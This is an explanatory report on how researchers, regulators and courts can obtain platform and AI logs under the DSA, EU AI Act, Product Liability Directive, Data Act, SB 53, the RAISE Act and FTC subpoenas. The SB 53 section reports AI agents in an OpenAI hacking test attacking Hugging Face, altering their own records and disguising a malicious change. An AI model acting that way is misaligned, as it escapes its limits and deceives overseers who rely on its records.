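To learn why a platform recommended or removed a post, researchers usually need access to data under Article 40(4). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. A university team might use it, for example, to find out whether a video app showed teenagers more extreme political videos after a change to its algorithm.

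The team has to work out what records the app might hold. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, and researchers may also request data the catalogues leave out. The regulation's examples include individual users' viewing histories, results of experiments with new features, and change logs for moderation systems. The team must explain why it needs the data, how it will protect it, and who is funding the project.

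A research team can apply through the regulator in its own country, but the regulator where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most large platforms, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The deciding regulator has 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which sets a deadline and the conditions of access. The team might get a copy of the data, or it might have to work in a secure computing environment and leave the data there.

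The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only if it doesn't have the data or if access would create a significant risk to its security or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. In this example, the app might argue that its records would reveal how it ranks videos. The regulator would consider whether the app had supported this claim, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the access conditions already prevented it. Commercial concerns don't automatically justify refusing access under the regulation, so the regulator could instead move the work to a secure environment or accept less detailed records that still answered the team's question.

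Defenders of confidential audits should like much of this arrangement because it protects the platform's secrets, but a public official, rather than the company, decides what protection is necessary. The platform also can't add its own rules on deleting data or restrict standard analysis software unless the regulator's request includes those terms, so researchers need not accept deletion rules like those Meta and TikTok impose on public data.

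If the platform objects to the regulator's decision, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator can decline, and its decision stands if mediation fails. The platform can also go to court. The law firm Matheson notes that a platform based in Ireland may have to appeal quickly under the country's broadcasting law if it thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data.

If every stage took the full time allowed, the process would last nearly eight months, not counting extensions or a court case. The regulation does not require a platform to preserve the requested data in the meantime, so the data may no longer exist by the time the regulator decides.

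### No approvals by September 2026

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had yet obtained any data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave at a conference in Hamburg on 16 September, and records that regulators had still approved none of the applications by then. Weller also described the platforms' data catalogues as superficial, so applicants still have to guess what the companies hold.

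*If at first you don't succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes what went wrong with one early application. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar wanted to study TikTok's part in Romania's 2024 presidential election because they suspected that hidden influencer marketing and paid live streams had given some candidates an unfair advantage. They asked for public posts that TikTok's research interface did not reliably supply, and for non-public data such as user reports and internal moderation guidelines.

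The researchers applied through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. The Irish regulator refused the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven requirements. For example, the regulator found that the researchers had not justified the data and time periods well enough or shown that they could keep the data secure. It also found that they had not proved they worked at universities, because they had sent documents in a language that was not official in Ireland.

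Two of the three had taken part in a pilot project on Article 40, so they knew the subject unusually well. They had written the application like a grant proposal, and concluded that it needed the evidence and legal care of a formal administrative case. They advise future applicants to involve their university's lawyers, security officers and data protection officers from the start. They accept much of the blame because they applied before the regulators had published guidance.

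TikTok's trade secrets played no part in the refusal, because the regulator never asked TikTok for the data. The same is presumably true of every other application up to September, so nobody knows yet how regulators will treat a trade secret objection. So far the main obstacle has been the vetting of researchers. Strict vetting is reasonable for data that could reveal the political interests of many people, and researchers can submit a better application after a first refusal. But a small research group without its own lawyers would find these requirements even harder to meet. The Irish regulator also has to handle most of the cases, because most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

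### The request about Google's AI Overviews

AlgorithmWatch was among the first to use Article 40(4) to ask about AI. In the first week of the new rules, it sent the German regulator a request for figures on how many people still visit a website after a Google search and how many stay on Google and read the AI Overview, a machine-written summary that appears above the ordinary results. The group's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that people who read these summaries will stop visiting news sites, which could then no longer afford to produce reliable information.

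Anyone can type in searches and see when a summary appears. AlgorithmWatch did this in September 2025, and several summaries wrongly named Olaf Scholz as Germany's current chancellor. But Google is much better placed than any outsider to measure what its users do next. Totals would answer the question, so AlgorithmWatch should not need anyone's personal search history. The request is a good test of the law because Google has little reason to object on privacy grounds.

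Sources disagree about whether AlgorithmWatch got the data. On 4 September 2026, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the group was "already using" its vetted access to study AI Overviews. Twelve days later, according to Bruns, Weller said that regulators had not approved any applications. AlgorithmWatch itself describes requesting data but not receiving any. Most likely, Vermeulen and Lemoine were referring to the request, and AlgorithmWatch was still waiting for an answer.

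### ChatGPT's searches and private chats

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, including those in Article 40.

The DSA has no category for AI systems, so ChatGPT qualified through its web search, which has about 159 million users in the EU. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because many conversations with it involve no web search. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the designation does not seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. It is therefore uncertain how many of OpenAI's records Article 40 covers, but the rules for other platforms suggest some likely answers.

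| ChatGPT record | Likely position under Article 40 |
|---|---|
| Conversations that users have posted on public pages | Probably public data under 40(12) |
| New answers to a researcher's own questions | Unclear under 40(12) |
| Totals for searches, cited websites and clicks | Strong case under 40(4) |
| Change logs and tests of new search features | Strong case under 40(4), perhaps with conditions to protect trade secrets |
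| Individual users' searches and the answers | Possible under 40(4), with strict privacy safeguards |
| Hidden reasoning traces from searches | Possible under 40(4) if OpenAI keeps them, but it could object on trade secret grounds |
| Private chats without a web search | Disputed |

The Commission's decision against X does not settle whether new ChatGPT answers count as publicly accessible data, which is the question that matters most to independent testers. If they do, the Commission's reasoning about X would make it hard for OpenAI to forbid eligible researchers from collecting them automatically. Researchers could argue that anyone can open ChatGPT and ask the same question. OpenAI could reply that a post on X exists before a researcher finds it, whereas ChatGPT writes each answer for one person.

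Private chats are a hard case partly because the designation may not cover them. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging service, and OpenAI could ask for similar treatment. However, the DSA also requires companies to assess risks from systems related to the designated service, and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function. The comparison with Snapchat is also imperfect because Snapchat messages pass between two people, while half of a ChatGPT conversation comes from the system that researchers want to study.

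Even if the designation covers private chats, regulators would have to decide whether researchers may read them. Article 40(4) doesn't exclude all private information, since the European Commission lists individual viewing histories among the data researchers can request. But a chat can reveal far more than a list of videos, including things about people who never used ChatGPT, and users have their own privacy claims over it. Researchers would need a legal basis under EU data protection law and to show that they couldn't answer their question with less intrusive data.

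They probably could show this for some questions. The DSA names harm to mental well-being as one of its risks, and a team might want to know how ChatGPT responds to people who talk about suicide. As with copied news articles, the team would need real chats to measure how often this happens, and testers can't easily imitate a conversation that has gone on for months. A regulator could let the team run software over the chats in a secure environment and take away only the counts. Someone would still have to read a sample to check that the software had classified the chats correctly.

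Article 40 would be much less useful for investigating a single incident, because it exists for research on risks to society. Goanta and Iamnitchi question whether it suits forensic work at all. The retailer in the refund example could not use Article 40, because the retailer is not a research organisation and its agent is not part of a search engine or platform with 45 million users.

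## What AI and product law says about keeping and handing over logs

The retailer needs a law that makes the host keep its records and lets an investigator read them. Since 2023, the European Union and two US states have passed laws that meet part of this need. Each law covers a different kind of company or harm. In July 2026, the EU postponed some of the most relevant duties its laws impose.

| Law | What it does about records | Applies from |
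|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | Lets users of connected products get the data those products generate | September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Makes developers document their models, and those with the riskiest models report serious incidents | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makes systems create logs and companies keep them | December 2027 or August 2028 |
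| EU Product Liability Directive | Lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Makes frontier developers report critical safety incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Makes large frontier developers report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

### The EU's logging duty

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or form part of a medical device. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

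Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the developer has to work out which events are relevant. The article does not mention reasoning traces, so a developer could argue that a log of inputs, decisions and errors is enough.

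*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even a log that records tool calls and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because failures often come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. For instance, a hiring log might show that a recruiter approved a rejection but not whether the recruiter had seen the reasons for it. This is a good argument for richer logs, but a company could read Article 12 as not requiring them.

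The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed them. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

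Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the logging duty. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

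Many systems will never have to comply with Article 12. Customer service in shops is not on the high-risk list, so the article probably wouldn't cover the retailer's refund agent even after 2027.

### Logs "under their control"

The AI Act requires both the provider and the deployer of a system to keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The provider (Article 19) develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. The deployer (Article 26(6)) is the organisation that uses the system in its work. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month period.

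Six months is much longer than the 30 days that OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API customers' data. But because of the words "under their control", a contract can determine who has the duty to keep the logs.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications. A software company built the agent on a laboratory's model, and a cloud host runs the model. The bank is the deployer and the software company is the provider. If their contract has every log delivered to the bank, the bank must keep the logs. If the software company runs the service and sends the bank only a score, the software company must keep them. If the host stores the model's reasoning traces without giving the bank or the software company access, neither company seems to control the traces. The host is not the provider or deployer of the bank's system, so neither article clearly requires it to keep them.

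The companies cannot cancel a legal duty by contract, but they can arrange their services so that it never applies to a particular record. How easily they can do this depends on the meaning of "control", which the Act does not define. If European courts read "control" as broadly as many US courts do, a bank with a contractual right to copies of a record would have to request them before the host deleted the record.

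Article 25(4) offers a partial remedy by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The software company could use this to ask the laboratory for traces, but would have to show that it could not meet its logging duty without them. A recital in the Act's explanatory introduction adds that suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts.

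### Reports of serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national regulators. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

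Article 73 also protects evidence. Until the provider has informed the regulator, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. Microsoft's EchoLeak fix, for example, made it impossible to test the original system later. Once the provider has informed the regulator, it may make such a change, so the regulator would have to act quickly to get a copy of the original.

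artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this duty took effect. However, the Digital Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until December 2027, companies can argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 73 to cover.

The Act already places a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing "systemic risk". Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has published a form for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

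A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. The attack on Hugging Face seems to be such a breach. But an internal model ran most of the agents, and it is unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company has not put on the EU market. The public might not know whether OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, because these reports are confidential.

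### What European regulators can see

Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 21 will let a national regulator demand logs from a provider that controls them. The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives the regulator "full access" to the system's documentation and the data used to train and test it, where the regulator needs them for its work. The provider may have to give this access remotely.

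Source code is harder to get. The regulator can have it only if it needs the code to assess whether the system complies, and has already tried tests and audits based on the provider's documents and data, or found them insufficient. This order is sensible because the documents may be enough to establish compliance without exposing the code. It also gives a company that wants to protect its code a reason to supply good documents. The CFTC's failed proposal for trading firms would have opened source code to inspection from the start.

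Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights have less direct access. Under the Omnibus, they ask the AI regulator for the documents, and the regulator should respond without undue delay. These authorities keep any powers other laws give them to question companies directly.

The European Commission investigates general-purpose models. It can request the documentation that the Act requires developers to prepare and, under *Article 91*, any further information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. Under *Article 92*, the Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses can be fined up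 to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. They could provide the access to the main model that METR and Redwood lacked, if the Act covers that model. The Commission could probably also demand existing logs if it needed them to check compliance. But the Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to keep logs of every use, so a company might have deleted a conversation months before the Commission asks for it.

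The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. One regulator can therefore examine both a laboratory's chatbot and the model behind it. The bank's loan agent would remain under national regulators because different companies built the agent and its underlying model.

### Secrecy after the regulator has the files

Regulators must keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only data that is strictly necessary, secure it against hackers and delete it as soon as they no longer need it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*. The article restricts what officials do with companies' secrets but does not give companies a general right to withhold them.

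A company could still cite the "strictly necessary" test to resist a broad request. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may obstruct the Act's transparency duties by claiming that even basic facts about how a system works are proprietary. Because of the deletion rule, the regulator might also no longer have the original logs to compare if a similar fault appeared in another system two years after an investigation.

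In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) argue that a company claiming secrecy should have to prove that the information is secret. An authority, not the company, would then decide how much to disclose, and a court could review the reasons. They base this partly on the EU court's ruling about CK's credit check, but that case concerned a person's right to their own data. Extending the ruling to the AI Act is Margoni and King's proposal, not settled law.

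Independent researchers get no logs under any of these articles. A university team cannot use Article 74, and it can take part in an evaluation under Article 92 only if the Commission appoints its members. It can read the public summary of a model's training data that Article 53 requires. But Margoni and King think the Commission's template leaves too much to the companies and makes the summaries hard to verify. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a national regulator, but the regulator does not have to share what it finds.

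The voluntary code of practice offers researchers a little more. Companies that signed it promised some outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including reasoning traces where available, and a form of safe harbor. The companies set the criteria for selecting evaluators. The access lets evaluators run new tests but does not give them other people's logs.

### When withholding evidence counts against the manufacturer

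In Europe, withholding records from an injured person will soon be much riskier for a company. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until then to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, without having to show that the manufacturer was careless.

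Claimants still have to show that the product was defective, and the evidence is often in the manufacturer's files. Articles 9 and 10 of the directive deal with this problem. Suppose a user ends up in hospital after taking an insulin dose that an AI app recommended. If the user gives the court a screenshot and a hospital report that make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it has. This could include the blood-sugar readings the app received, the model version and earlier reports of wrong doses. The company may also have to compile existing data into a new document that the court can understand.

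The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees them. If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the app was defective. The user must still prove the injury and that the defect caused it, but the court also presumes causation if that kind of defect typically causes that kind of injury. The company can try to rebut both presumptions, though it may need the withheld log to do so.

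Northpointe, by contrast, kept its method secret while Loomis bore the consequences of the score. The directive penalizes the owner of a secret for withholding it. This penalty is also more dependable than the adverse inferences that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw, because the company cannot avoid it by declining to be audited.

The penalty is weaker if the logs no longer exist. The duty covers evidence at the company's disposal, so a company that deleted its logs on an ordinary schedule could say it had nothing to disclose. But if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, the court can still presume it once the user shows that it is likely, and a company without logs would struggle to prove otherwise. Under the directive's recitals, a court may also presume a defect if a product lacks logging equipment that the law requires. That could give Article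 12 considerable force after 2027, since a company with missing logs could lose a lawsuit as well as pay a fine.

The directive does not help everyone who needs a log, because only individuals can claim under it, and not for purely financial losses. The retailer therefore could not use it to recover the false refunds. The directive's recitals also exclude information itself, such as the text of an e-book. A chatbot company might argue that bad advice is information rather than a software fault, and courts will have to decide how far to accept that argument. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability law that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in a wider range of claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

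### Why the Data Act created no ownership right

In 2017 the European Commission considered creating a new property right in machine-generated data, but it did not take the idea further. This "data producer's right" would have let the owner or long-term user of a device control the use of the non-personal data it generated. Critics argued that companies already produced plenty of data without such a right, and that several parties could claim the same record.

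The Data Act of 2023 gives anyone who owns, rents or leases a connected product, such as a car, a tractor or a robot vacuum cleaner, access to the data it generates. The company that holds the data must supply it free of charge and at the same quality the company itself has. The user can also tell the company to send the data to someone else, such as an investigator. The company may use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user.

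A company can protect trade secrets in the data, but it has to follow a procedure:

- It identifies the secret and agrees with the user on safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement.
- If they cannot agree, or the user breaks the agreement, it can withhold or stop sharing the secret data.
- It can refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, when it shows that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the safeguards.
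- It must explain a refusal in writing and notify a national authority, and the user can challenge the decision.

The farmer whose automated tractor damaged a neighbour's fence could use these rules to get the tractor's speed and position records without settling who owns them. The Act is less useful for most AI records. It covers voice assistants when they interact with a connected product, but not an ordinary chatbot on a website. Its recitals also exclude information that a company infers from the data with complex proprietary algorithms, which would leave out many risk scores and other derived data.

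Another part of the Act helps customers switch cloud suppliers. A supplier must let a departing customer take the customer's inputs, outputs and related metadata, but need not hand over its own trade secrets. If the host's AI service counts as a cloud service under the Act, a European retailer could use this rule to collect any logs that still existed. The host would probably withhold the reasoning traces.

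### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but the developer does not have to attach logs.

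The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names. Developers must also publish safety documents, from which they may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is one of the few rules in American AI law that make a company preserve what it has redacted, but it does not cover incident logs.

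*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* states that this law did not require a report of the Hugging Face attack. Developers must report four kinds of incident, and the attack was not one of them.

| What a developer must report | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury | No known death or injury |
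| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage | No known harm on that scale |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

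The last category could apply here, because OpenAI designed the test to measure the agents' hacking skill, not to see whether they would deceive it. Some agents altered their own records, and one disguised a malicious change as an innocent one. The developer is the first to judge whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company that decides an event does not qualify need not report it to the state, so officials may never review that decision.

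SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not among those recipients, so an engineer who spoke to METR without permission might have no protection under this law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred, and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Developers may make similar redactions. The faster deadline would not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, which happened before the law's effective date and would have raised the same question about what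 counts as an incident.

### Federal bills and the FTC's subpoenas

Congress has not given outside auditors a general right to examine AI companies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closest to compulsory testing. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to join an evaluation programme run by the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

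The VET AI Act, a milder bill, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidelines for independent audits. The guidelines could help auditors agree on methods, but a company could still refuse to give them access. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already demand records. It polices unfair and deceptive business practices, which can include false statements about safety or privacy. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios had reported the story first, in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026).

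The FTC used civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), a person familiar with the investigation told Axios that each demand was more than 50 pages long and included questions about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to send demands to "third-party AI organizations". If these include outside evaluators, the FTC could obtain their notes too, much as the IRS obtained the right to Arthur Young's papers. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

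A company cannot defeat an FTC demand for logs just by calling them trade secrets. It can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The FTC must keep the files it receives confidential, and the public cannot obtain them through a freedom of information request. Outsiders may learn what the logs contained only if the agency sues or publishes a settlement.

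The FTC can also demand information for a general study, without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. It can publish the findings of such a study after removing trade secrets, which makes this power more useful to researchers than an investigation whose records stay private. Once a company receives either kind of demand, it normally has to stop routinely deleting relevant records. The FTC sent its October demands about three months after the attack on Hugging Face. If a company deleted its logs after 30 days, those from the attack would have been gone for two months by then, unless it had already decided to save them.
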